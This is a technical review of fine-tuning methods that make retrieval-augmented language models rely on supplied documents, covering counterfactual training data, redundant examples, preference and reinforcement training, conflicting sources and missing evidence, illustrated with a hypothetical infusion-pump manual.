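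The largest model, PaLM 540B, followed altered passages 24 times as often after KAFT as after noisy fine-tuning, and did about as well on ordinary passages. It was also six times as good at not copying an answer from an irrelevant passage. Without KAFT, larger models ignored altered passages more often than smaller ones.

Most of the improvement in following altered passages came from the counterfactual examples, but cleaner data also helped a great deal without them. The next comparison shows the share of altered passages that each model followed after training on data with no counterfactual passages, with the noisiest set first.

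| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer demonstrated whether or not the passage supports it | 15% | 37% |
| Passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| Passage must also pass stricter checks, including an entailment model | 33% | 54% |
| Stricter checks, and TriviaQA removed | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA was the noisiest of the four datasets because its passages came from a search system. The difference between the second and third rows matters to anyone who attaches passages to existing answers. For PaLM 62B, checking that the passage contained the answer's words recovered only a small part of the loss.

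The last row is harder to interpret because removing a whole dataset changes more than the amount of noise. A model as large as PaLM 62B could probably already answer many TriviaQA questions without a passage. Removing the dataset may therefore also have removed many passages that only repeated what the model had already learned, and such passages can cause a separate problem.

Li and colleagues found little sign that training on counterfactual examples teaches the model false facts. When they asked PaLM 62B the training questions with no passage, its answers matched the fake ones 1.4% of the time before training and 1.3% after. The largest rise, in a smaller model, was from 6.1% to 7.2%.

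KAFT needs changing for expert data because it trains the model to give its own closed-book answer when the passage is irrelevant. If the question is about a pump the model doesn't know, that answer is a guess. These answers also differ between models, so a developer who keeps this part of KAFT has to rebuild the data for each new base model.

When training data contains context noise, the developer should keep some of the prompts whose documents lack the answer and change what their answers demonstrate, rather than delete all of these prompts. Li and colleagues found that models trained only on relevant passages were the most easily misled by irrelevant ones. *TriageRAG* (2026) similarly reports that training mixtures in which at most 2% of the prompts lacked the evidence did not improve on the model from the previous stage of training, while mixtures with 10% or more did better.

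### Documents that repeat what the model knows

Even a dataset in which every passage supports its answer can make a model rely less on documents. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked context reliance while they fine-tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters on three general instruction datasets. They tested the models every 50 training steps on three sets of conflicts:

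- biographies of 500 real people with details swapped;
- 400 questions about invented world events, with the answers at varied positions in the passage;
- instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

Llama 2 7B's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in training on the TULU dataset, then fell to about 35%. Over the same period, its average score kept rising on four standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer appears in the passage. A developer watching only such benchmarks would therefore miss the fall. Context reliance also rose and then fell with the other models and datasets.

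Goyal and colleagues then tested possible causes, mostly with Llama 2 7B and the Alpaca dataset.

| Change | Did context reliance still fall? |
| --- | --- |
| Remove training examples that name countries or capitals, then test on capitals | Yes |
| Keep only the examples that come with a context, about 30% of Alpaca | Yes |
| Train on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer | Yes |
| Remove the quarter of Alpaca that the model finds easiest to predict without the context | Barely |
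| Remove the same quarter of SQuAD | No |

The first result shows that the model was not just memorising facts that the test later contradicted. The second and third show that having a document in every prompt is not enough. Removing the examples in which the model could predict the answer without reading the document did help. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain this, since cutting Alpaca to the examples with a context also shrank the dataset but did not stop the fall.

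The fall also occurred when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, and when they told the model to answer only from the context. It usually began well before the end of the first pass through the data, so it was not ordinary overfitting.

A document can be redundant in two ways. The model may already know the answer, as when a question asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and the document summarizes his career. The start of the answer can also reveal the rest, because in SFT the model predicts each token after seeing all the correct tokens before it. If the document contains only the name of a country and the answer lists its five top goalscorers, the model can infer the country from the first player listed and recall the other four without the document.

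Long expert answers have the same weakness. In the Corvane 3 answer, the model needs the manual to predict "downstream occlusion", but after that it can predict most of the explanation of clamps and kinks from general knowledge. It needs the manual again for only a few tokens, such as "three seconds" and "450".

### Why reliance rises and then falls

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern with a one-layer network that divides its attention between the document and the subject of the question. A simplified version needs only one variable. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention on the document. Let $v_d$ be how strongly the document favours the correct answer and $v_s$ how strongly the subject alone favours it, through the model's memory. The score of the correct answer is

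$$z = \alpha v_d + (1 - \alpha) v_s$$

If the scores of the wrong answers stay fixed and the model gives the correct answer probability $p$, one training example pushes $\alpha$ upwards in proportion to

$$(1 - p)(v_d - v_s)$$

The push is positive when the document is a better guide than the model's memory and negative when it is a worse one. The push shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the answer.

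Suppose half the examples need the document, with $v_d = 3$ and $v_s = 0$. The other half are redundant, with $v_d = 3$ and $v_s = 5$. Early in training, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 on the first kind and 0.70 on the second. Later, these probabilities reach 0.97 and 0.90.

| Stage | Example that needs the document | Redundant example | Net push towards the document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
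| Early | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 | 0.30 × (−2) = −0.60 | +2.25 |
| Late | 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 | 0.10 × (−2) = −0.20 | −0.11 |

At first, the model makes larger errors on the examples that need the document, so those examples control the direction of training. Once the model has learned to use the document on them, most of the remaining error is on examples where the document is redundant, and the model can reduce that error by relying on memory.

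The proof covers only two training steps in the one-layer network, with a suitable learning rate and only the attention weights changing. Attention to the context also rose and fell in Llama 2, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this shows cause and effect in a large model. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

Another of their results applies directly to expert data. When the other weights can change too, the model starts to memorise answers it could at first get only from the document, so useful examples become redundant. Nearly every Corvane 3 example needs the manual at the start, but fewer may need it after several passes. This should happen slowly if the model already uses the document well, because it gains little from memorising answers it already predicts correctly.

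Comparisons of finished models partly support this. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), most pretrained models followed statements that contradicted their knowledge at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instruction tuning reduced the average accuracy loss from context by 40% to 70%. Finished models have usually had several kinds of training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of redundant examples.

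### What the remedies achieved

Goyal and colleagues tried adding examples with counterfactual passages to the training data. Adding one for every ten examples in Alpaca clearly improved the model's reliance on the altered biographies, but not on the altered sayings. The model seems to have learned to accept a swapped name in a passage without learning to follow the prompt in general. Its accuracy on SQuAD also fell from 76% to 62%. When they added only one for every hundred examples in TULU, SQuAD accuracy and context reliance both barely changed.

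They also tried updating only the weights that control where attention goes, hoping the model would memorise less. This helped with the invented world events but not with the biographies or sayings, and it could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

Filtering worked better, though it lowered benchmark scores too when applied to Alpaca. It is also impractical for many general datasets because they don't store the document separately from the question. Filtering is easier with grounded expert data, since the developer knows which text is the manual and can measure the loss with and without it.

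Removing too many examples may also do harm, because *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* reported lower reading scores after training on unfamiliar synthetic facts. Developers should therefore compare the filtered dataset with the full one before discarding a quarter of the examples.

### Scarce examples and the chat format

Developers rarely fine-tune on grounded demonstrations alone. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that general training data seldom requires a model to use the text it receives.

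They began with a simple retrieval test, hiding one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking the model for that sentence's information. Most of the eight open models they tried did worse after instruction tuning than before. The drop was largely tied to the chat template, the set of markers that shows which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Llama 2 13B recovered 95.8% of the key words without the template and 92.1% with it. Most differences were about this size, though one model fell from 99.3% to 84.7%.

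Performance largely recovered without the markers, so instruction tuning had not destroyed the models' ability to find the sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to give less weight to any text marked as coming from the user. They also found less attention on that text when the markers were present. A typical RAG system puts the manual pages in the user's part of the prompt.

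To estimate how much of the training data depended on the user's text, they measured a small model's attention to that text as it processed each demonstrated answer. They counted an example as dependent if the average attention score was above 0.6. By this measure, 10% of ShareGPT examples were dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the WizardLM share falls from 34% at a cutoff of 0.5 to 6% at 0.8. The score also includes attention to the question, so it is only a rough measure of dependence on a document.

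To fix this, they added a special indicator token to the user's message in each dependent example during training, and then to every test prompt. These results are for Llama 2 7B, with ordinary fine-tuning first and training with the indicator second. MT-Bench tests general conversation and is scored out of 10.

| Training data | Hidden sentence recovered | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
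| ShareGPT | 33.8% → 70.1% | 76.8% → 79.1% | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% → 97.3% | 83.8% → 85.8% | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% → 92.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 5.78 → 6.23 |

The indicator token helped most where ordinary fine-tuning had done the most damage. SQuAD accuracy rose with all three models and all three datasets, but by only 0.2 to 2.9 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can associate the token with other features the marked examples share, such as a particular style, especially when there are few examples. This may explain the fall on MT-Bench after training on ShareGPT.

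The indicator makes a model somewhat better at finding information in a prompt. But none of these tests includes a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, so the indicator may not make the model answer with a revised reset time instead of the one it learned.

### Preference and reinforcement training

Preference training can show the model the mistake of answering from memory, whereas ordinary SFT shows it only the answer it should give. For each altered passage, Bi and colleagues paired a faithful answer, which followed the passage, with a stubborn one, which gave the true fact. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the faithful answer. In one example, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and name Željko Komšić as the US president. The question is who is head of state in Moore's country, so the faithful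 answer is Komšić and the stubborn one is Charles III.

The next figures are the share of the simplest ConFiQA questions on which each model gave the passage's answer.

| Model | Before | SFT on faithful answers | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

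Other results cast doubt on Bi and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can't teach this behaviour well. KAFT, a form of SFT, greatly increased context reliance. Si and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 70.3% with SFT on 10,000 synthetic questions. The tiny changes in the table suggest that the SFT in that comparison was too light or otherwise ineffective.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, however, SFT lowered the same model's accuracy with ordinary search results from 44.8% to 21.0%. Reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 questions did better on both tests, with 80.9% on ConFiQA and 51.7% with search results. The questions came with four kinds of context: plain passages, passages that required several steps of reasoning, mixtures of unrelated passages, and counterfactual passages. Replacing the counterfactual examples with factual ones lowered the average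 on short-answer tests from 73.1% to 67.8%. Replacing either the multi-step or the mixed examples with plain ones lowered it by about three or four points, so variety also mattered.

Their method rewards a correct short answer, which a program can check. It also has the model write a long answer, replaces the passage with that answer, and gives a second reward if the model can still answer the question. Without this second reward, models learned to copy fragments of the passage even when they should have written full sentences. But the reward doesn't check every claim. A long answer could state the correct reset time, add an invented warning, and still receive the full reward.

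*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for altered passages or human labels. The model answers each question once with the document and once without it. A separate checker scores how well the document supports each answer, and the model learns to prefer the first answer when its score is sufficiently higher. Later rounds compare answers from successive versions of the model. On a set of altered passages, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 73.5% to 90.1%, compared with 82.8% for the method of Bi and colleagues, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 79.4% to 84.8%. The approach suits expert material because it needs only questions and documents, but any mistakes the checker makes affect the training.

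Gains on one model may not carry over to another. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Bi and colleagues' preference method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on ConFiQA's simplest questions from 49.0% to 76.7% but slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's, from 64.2% to 63.9%. Si and colleagues' reinforcement method raised Qwen3-8B's score to 86.5%.

For longer answers, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that SFT kept a model well grounded when the demonstrations used only the supplied claims, and that preference training improved grounding further. A developer can therefore start with SFT on such demonstrations and add preference training if the model still answers from memory.

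### Working rules and the evidence for them

Removing unsupported answers should come first. The KAFT results support this well, since context reliance rose with each cleaner dataset in both models, although the cleaning steps also changed other things. The order matters because the filter used by Goyal and colleagues keeps examples that are hard to predict without the document. Unsupported answers are also hard to predict, so the filter can't detect this context noise and, used alone, would tend to keep the noisiest examples.

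Measuring the base model's loss with and without the document can help separate the two problems. For "450" in the earlier Corvane example, the two losses were about 3.0 and 0.05.

| Loss without the document | Loss with it | Likely reason | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | The document supplies the fact | Keep |
| Low | Low | The model already knew the fact | Consider removing |
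| High | High | The document lacks the fact, or the model can't find it | Check by hand |

It is better to measure the loss on the words that carry specialist facts than on the whole answer. Otherwise, a long explanation full of predictable words could make a useful example look redundant.

The evidence for filtering out redundant examples is moderate. Filtering worked on two datasets, but the detailed tests were mostly on one old 7-billion-parameter model, and benchmark scores fell on Alpaca. Expert data about new or obscure equipment may need little filtering, since few of its answers are in the model's memory. Redundant examples are more likely to come from the general instruction data that developers mix with it.

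The evidence for stopping early is broader but less direct. Context reliance peaked early in every combination of model and dataset that Goyal and colleagues report, but those datasets were general. The peak may come later, or not at all, when nearly every example needs its document. The practical approach is to save the model at regular intervals and test each version on a small set of altered documents as well as on ordinary questions, because choosing by standard benchmarks alone would mean stopping too late.

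Training on counterfactual documents has the strongest evidence as a way to make a model accept changed facts in a passage. Li et al. and Si et al. both found clear benefits. There is only weak evidence that these benefits extend to other conflicts, and the fall in SQuAD accuracy shows that too many altered passages can harm ordinary reading comprehension. There is no good evidence for any particular share of altered passages in the training data, so a developer should start with a small share and increase it only if test results improve.

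For the Corvane 3, the developer could copy the E-47 record and change the reset from three seconds to six in both the manual page and the demonstrated answer, while keeping the question the same. A model that ignores the page can then do no better than assign equal probability to the two times, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on that token. Reading the page brings the loss close to zero. The developer must keep the altered page out of the hospital's search system, because a model trained this way will also follow a dangerously wrong page.

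## Documents that are wrong or contradict the model

Training on altered pages teaches a model to follow its documents, including those that are wrong by accident. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) points out that both answers were faithful to pages the search had found, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. A developer could instead train the model to distrust documents that contradict its memory, but then it might reject correct new information.

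Suppose again that a model remembers the Corvane 3's three-second reset, but the page in its prompt gives five seconds.

| What happened | Document | Model's memory | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer changed the reset | Five seconds | Three seconds | Five seconds |
| Someone mistyped the page | Five seconds | Three seconds | Three seconds |

The question, the document and the model's memory are the same in both rows. A model with no other information must respond the same way to both, so no training can make it right every time. Training can only change how often it follows the document. To do better, the model needs more information, such as the page's date or publisher.

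Documents also contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions retrieve contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous, and Pham and Tran cite a figure of 57% for web queries.

Recent models may already tend to follow a document even when it is wrong. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write short texts from true, false and fictional data about Czech and Slovak subjects. A judge model, Kimi K3, rated the texts' faithfulness to the data from 1 to 5, and those based on false data scored only 0.05 lower than those based on true data. For models like these, errors in the documents may be a bigger risk than failure to follow them.

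### Training data in which the document always wins

In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 examples for training models to follow a document rather than their own memory. A program makes each example in four steps.

1. Take a question, passage and answer from SQuAD or TriviaQA.
2. Find the name, date or number in the passage that matches the answer.
3. Replace it throughout the passage with another item of the same type, from a bank of 76,953.
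4. Use the replacement as the demonstrated answer.

This takes less compute than having a language model write plausible fakes, as KAFT did, but it produces some odd passages. In one, the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois", and Chicago's baseball team is the Amritsar White Sox. A model might learn to pick out whichever name looks out of place, which wouldn't help it notice a document that says five seconds instead of three. The program also rejected 43% of the original questions, mostly because it couldn't match the answer to a name, date or number, so the data contains few answers that describe a procedure.

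An automatic check found no faults in 200 examples, but all of them came from the SQuAD half. In one of the TriviaQA examples that Ju and colleagues print, the answer is "Sri Lanka", but the quoted passage still says the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. As printed, that example is context noise and would teach the model to ignore its passage.

Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on this data. The KAFT results suggest that doing so would make the model rely more on the context. But the target answer follows the document in every conflict in the dataset, so a model trained only on these examples would never see a case where it should reject an error in the document, such as a typo.

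### What gives a fictitious passage away

*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) tried to train models to resist false passages. Each of its 1,653 examples pairs a passage from a real document with a fictitious one written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote the question and answer, using only the real passage. After one pass through the training portion, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the test questions rose from 77.0% to 98.2%.

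GPT-4o again served as the judge. It received only the real passage and marked an answer inaccurate if it contained details from anywhere else. An incomplete answer could therefore count as accurate, although the trained model also scored well on helpfulness.

The project's code, Pints AI's *Finetune Bench RAG*, prompts GPT-4o to make the fictitious file about a different company, person or place, and then shuffles the order of the two passages. This leaves at least three possible cues to which passage is fictitious.

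| Cue in the training data | Does it exist in live use? |
| --- | --- |
| The question names the subject of the real passage | Yes, if the wrong page is about something else |
| The question shares wording with the real passage, because GPT-4o wrote it from that passage | Less often, since users usually ask before seeing the page |
| Only the fictitious passage has GPT-4o's style | Not reliably |

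Lee and colleagues did not measure which cues the model used, and their test examples contain the same cues. They acknowledge that GPT-4o's passages may differ from real retrieval errors. Checking that a passage is about the subject of the question is useful, but training with distractors already teaches it. That check wouldn't catch a mistyped page about the Corvane 3, which names the right pump and reads like any other page of the manual.

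A harder test would use two passages about the same device, written in the same style and differing in one number. If the model didn't already know the number and the prompt gave no date or publisher, it should do no better than chance at picking the correct one.

### Training a model to fall back on memory

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, train a model to use its own knowledge when a passage is wrong. Their method, TRACE, builds the training data from debates between models.

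1. The model to be trained answers the question without a passage.
2. It answers again with the passage. A stronger model criticises the answer, and the first model can revise it over as many as five rounds, until a judge model stops the debate.
3. The researchers compare the answers with the reference answer. They label the example "internal" if only memory was right, "external" if only the passage was right, and "both" if the two were right. They drop it if neither was.
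4. They train the model to give the right answer and avoid wrong ones that came up in the debate.

Leaving out some weights, the main loss for a question $q$ and document $d$ is

$$L = -\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid q, d) - \lambda \log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(y^- \mid q, d)\bigr)$$

where $y^+$ is the right answer, $y^-$ is a wrong answer from the debate, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages the wrong one. The finished model answers alone, so the debates add no cost in use.

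The main tests used ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues' benchmark of altered passages. Bi and colleagues count the altered passage's answer as correct, whereas Huang and colleagues count the true answer. Developers can therefore use the same passage to train a model to give either answer, depending on which they want. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the simplest questions.

| Method | Correct passages | Wrong passages |
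| --- | --- | --- |
| No passage | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Passage, no training | 74.4% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 74.7% | 22.0% |
| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% |

TRACE improved accuracy with both correct and wrong passages. Some of the gain came from preventing incomplete answers rather than from choosing a source. Models trained on conflicts sometimes stopped partway through an answer, giving "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom", and TRACE includes extra loss terms to prevent this. Removing these terms lowered the average score over six tests from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debates lowered it to 62.8%.

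The method is less useful for expert data, because the "internal" label will almost never apply to facts that were missing from the model's training data. The labels also depend on reference answers, which aren't available in live use, so the model must then rely on its own confidence and on how plausible the passage looks.

Methods that adjust a model's output without training it have the same trade-off. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), correcting the output more strongly towards the model's memory generally improved accuracy on misleading passages but reduced it on reliable ones.

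### A stated prior instead of a fixed rule

Pham and Tran argue that no fixed preference for the document or for memory can work everywhere. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that give the right answer. A fixed rule then has an expected score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S_{\text{right}} + (1 - \pi)\, S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its average scores with right and wrong documents. Always following the document gives $2\pi - 1$, which is 0.8 for a collection that is right 90% of the time and −0.5 for one that is right 25% of the time. A system that knows $\pi$ can choose the best rule for each collection, so in principle it never does worse than a fixed rule and often does better. The proof assumes that collections differ only in how often they are wrong, and not in what their errors look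 like.

The GRACE benchmark keeps each question the same and changes only the Wikidata facts supplied with it. The fact that determines the answer may be correct, missing, replaced by a false one, or accompanied by a false one. Scores are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on correct facts and −57 to −74 on false ones. Two methods that started from the model's memory avoided most of that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 on correct facts.

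Measuring how strongly the document and the model disagree doesn't solve the problem. AdaCAD pushes the answer towards the context in proportion to how much the context changes the model's predictions. When the supplied facts were false, the push was about equally strong whether the model's own answer was right or wrong (0.375 and 0.367 on average). When Llama 3.1 8B knew the answer and the supplied fact was false, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

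In Pham and Tran's system, the model writes notes of what it knows, and a small trained network assigns a confidence to each note. The model then reports what is in the context and what its own knowledge suggests. A final component uses a value of $\pi$ set by the developer to choose an answer or abstain. The system scored 45.3 on GRACE, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method tested.

The gains were less dependable elsewhere. On ClashEval, a benchmark in which 89% of the documents had been altered, the Llama version of the system averaged 49% confidence in answers that were right 18% of the time. On housing law questions, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the Qwen version scored 2.0, while plain reading scored 11.4. A stated prior doesn't make up for missing knowledge, so the system is a poor fit for specialist equipment.

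### Weighing a document against the model's confidence

A simplified calculation shows what the prior does. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the document is right, and $p$ the probability that the model's own answer is right, both judged before comparing the two answers. Assume that the two sources are right or wrong independently of each other, and that two wrong answers always differ. When the sources disagree, the three possibilities have these weights:

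- document right, memory wrong: $\pi(1-p)$
- memory right, document wrong: $(1-\pi)p$
- both wrong: $(1-\pi)(1-p)$

Suppose 95% of the manual's claims are right and the model assigns 80% probability to its own answer. The weights are 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 and 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives the first row of the table.

| $\pi$ | $p$ | Document right | Memory right | Both wrong |
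| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 80% | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 97% | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| 70% | 60% | 48% | 31% | 21% |

The model should follow the document in the first case and its memory in the second. In the third, the document is more likely to be right than the model's memory but is still probably wrong, so the model should abstain under Pham and Tran's scoring. The more heavily errors are penalized, the more confident the model should be before answering. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%, so even the 79% in the first row is too low.

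The first two weights differ by $\pi - p$, so the document is more likely to be right whenever $\pi$ is larger than $p$. This holds even if the two sources' errors are correlated, as long as $\pi$ and $p$ are accurate for the question at hand. However, the percentages in the table and the decision to abstain depend on the errors being independent.

Getting accurate values is harder. A developer can estimate $\pi$ by checking a sample of claims from each source, but $p$ can be badly wrong after a revision. A model trained on the old manual may still assign 97% probability to three seconds after the manufacturer has changed the reset to five. The calculation would then wrongly favour memory. Evidence that the page is a newer official edition should override the model's confidence.

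### The right source depends on the task

Even when the developer knows which source is true, the model shouldn't always give the true answer. If a user asks for a summary of a report, the model should convey what the report says, but if the user asks for a fact-check, it should point out the errors. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) tested six models on tasks that called for different uses of the same passages, such as copying a sentence, answering only from the passage and answering only from memory.

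Conflicts between the passage and the model's knowledge had little effect on copying but hurt performance on the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it had to answer from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. In both cases, GPT-5.2 therefore relied partly on the wrong source despite explicit instructions.

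Adding an explanation to a passage that contradicted the models' memory made them rely on the passage more. This helped when the task required the passage's answer and hurt when it required an answer from memory. A dataset that rewards only one of these behaviours may also harm the other, so the training prompts should make clear which one the task requires. For example, a model answering a nurse's question should give the manual's current instruction, but a model proofreading a draft manual should point out anything it believes is wrong.

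Conflicts also affect the models that developers use to check answers. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o was asked only to compare an answer based on this passage with a reference, but it marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was harmful. A developer who trains on altered manuals should therefore have people review the answers that a model judge rejects.

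### Curating sources and reporting disagreements

Good curation raises $\pi$ for every question. A hospital can remove withdrawn manuals, correct known errors and keep informal advice in a separate collection. It's usually easier to fix a mistyped page once than to train a model to detect the error.

Each passage in the prompt should also carry its publisher, edition and date, which can separate the two cases in the opening table. The search system should take these labels from its own records, because a page can contain a false claim that it is official. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) warns that misleading descriptions of a source could steer a model's judgment.

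Labels help only if the model learns to use them. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review from November 2026, says it is still unresolved which source should have authority. It proposes testing models on the same question with verified updates and with plausible false ones, and varying the dates and origins while keeping the candidate answers the same. Developers can build training examples in the same way.

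| Passages and their labels | Demonstrated answer |
| --- | --- |
| Current Corvane 3 manual: five seconds. Withdrawn manual: three seconds. | Hold the Stop key for five seconds. The withdrawn manual said three. |
| Current Corvane 3 manual: three seconds. Unofficial forum post: five seconds. | Hold the Stop key for three seconds, as the current manual says. A forum post says five, but it isn't an official source. |
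| Current Corvane 3 manual: five seconds. Current quick guide: three seconds. | The current manual says five seconds, but the current quick guide says three. Check with the equipment department before clearing the code. |

In the first two rows, the model can't succeed by always choosing the longer time or always distrusting the older figure. The third row shows it how to report a conflict that the labels don't settle. Models may need this practice, since *ConflictScore* cites earlier work in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered overconfidently.

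Reporting a disagreement between a document and the model's own memory is riskier. Pham and Tran's system uses a template like "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." If the base model doesn't remember Y, a demonstration in this form teaches it to invent a memory, so the developer should first confirm with a recall test that the base model gives Y without the document. For a pump the model has never seen, the demonstrations should report only disagreements between documents. Most training examples should still have sources that agree, or the model may learn to report conflicts that don't exist.

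## What to demonstrate when the documents do not hold the answer

Sometimes the search finds nothing useful. A nurse asks about E-47 on a Corvane 3, and the prompt fills up with the cleaning guide and a page on battery faults. This is a retrieval failure, meaning that the supplied passages don't contain what the question needs. Every finished system will meet such prompts, so the training data should include some, and the developer has to choose an answer to pair with them. There are four candidates:

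- the expert's answer, just as if the manual were there;
- the model's own closed-book answer;
- a refusal;
- a partial answer that gives what the documents support and names what they lack.

### Missing, partial and ambiguous evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that a developer can apply to any prompt. Documents $C$ are sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if there is a plausible answer $A'$ to $Q$ given the information in $C$. A plausible answer is one of the right sort, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

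Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it also works on live questions. $A'$ doesn't have to be true either. A manual page that gives the wrong reset time because of a typo is still sufficient context, and it causes the problem described in the previous section.

Documents are insufficient when they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Any of these problems can arise with the nurse's question about what to do when a Corvane 3 stops and shows E-47.

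| Documents in the prompt | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Corvane 3 manual: alarm codes and clearing alarms | Sufficient |
| Corvane 3 manual: battery faults and cleaning the case | Missing |
| Corvane 3 manual: alarm codes only | Partial: the meaning of E-47 but not how to clear it |
| Alarm codes, and a loose sheet headed "Corvane: clearing alarms" with no model number | Ambiguous: the sheet may describe the Corvane 2 |

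Joren and colleagues use examples to settle some borderline cases. A document that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it also said that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Context can be sufficient even when the question is ambiguous. If someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the documents describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and one from California who plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. By the same reasoning, a nurse who doesn't name the pump can get a good answer if the prompt contains both manuals, as long as the answer labels each pump's instructions with its name.

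A model can sort examples by whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. On 115 deliberately hard examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the documents matched those labels 81% of the time.

Definitions of an answerable question differ when the documents contain only part of the answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, call a question answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. By that definition, the alarm codes page alone makes the nurse's question answerable, but Joren and colleagues would call the page insufficient. If a developer labels prompts with one definition and takes training targets from a project that used the other, the model will learn to refuse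 or answer in the wrong cases.

### Demonstrating the expert's answer anyway

RAFT, the recipe for training with distractors, uses the first target. It keeps the supporting passage in the prompt for a chosen share $P$ of the examples. The remaining prompts contain only distractors, but the demonstrated answer is the same as it would be with the passage. Zhang and colleagues write that leaving the passage out works by "compelling the model to memorize answers".

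The best value of $P$, the percentage of training examples that keep the supporting passage, varied across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. It was 40%, 60% or 100% depending on the dataset, so omitting the passage didn't help on at least one of them. Every test prompt contained the supporting passage and four distractors, so the experiment doesn't measure what the model does when retrieval fails, which is the case one would expect examples without the passage to prepare it for.

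With expert data, these examples bring back the original problem, because without the Corvane 3 page the model can again lower its loss on "450" only by memorising or guessing. At $P = 80\%$, 200 of every 1,000 demonstrations are closed-book training with irrelevant text attached. RAFT's answers also quote their evidence word for word. As the recipe is written, an example without the supporting passage still includes a quotation from it, so the model is trained to quote a document it can't see. I expect this to cause problems in a system whose users rely on the quotations, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test for it.

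The omissions might help because Zhang and colleagues test on their training documents, so the model can use memorised facts when the search is poor or it misreads a passage. Their three datasets in this experiment also draw on Wikipedia, much of which Llama 2 had probably seen in pretraining, so fewer of the answers were outside its knowledge.

*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025) criticises RAFT for what it calls conditional memorization bias. In RAFT, some questions appear with their supporting passage and others without it, so the model learns to read the passage for the first group and recall the answer for the second. The paper's remedy is to mix in versions of the data in which every question has its passage and versions in which none does, and to add paraphrases of each answer. That makes sense for a developer who wants the facts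 in the weights, but it is the separate training job described earlier, with the same risk of disturbing facts already there.

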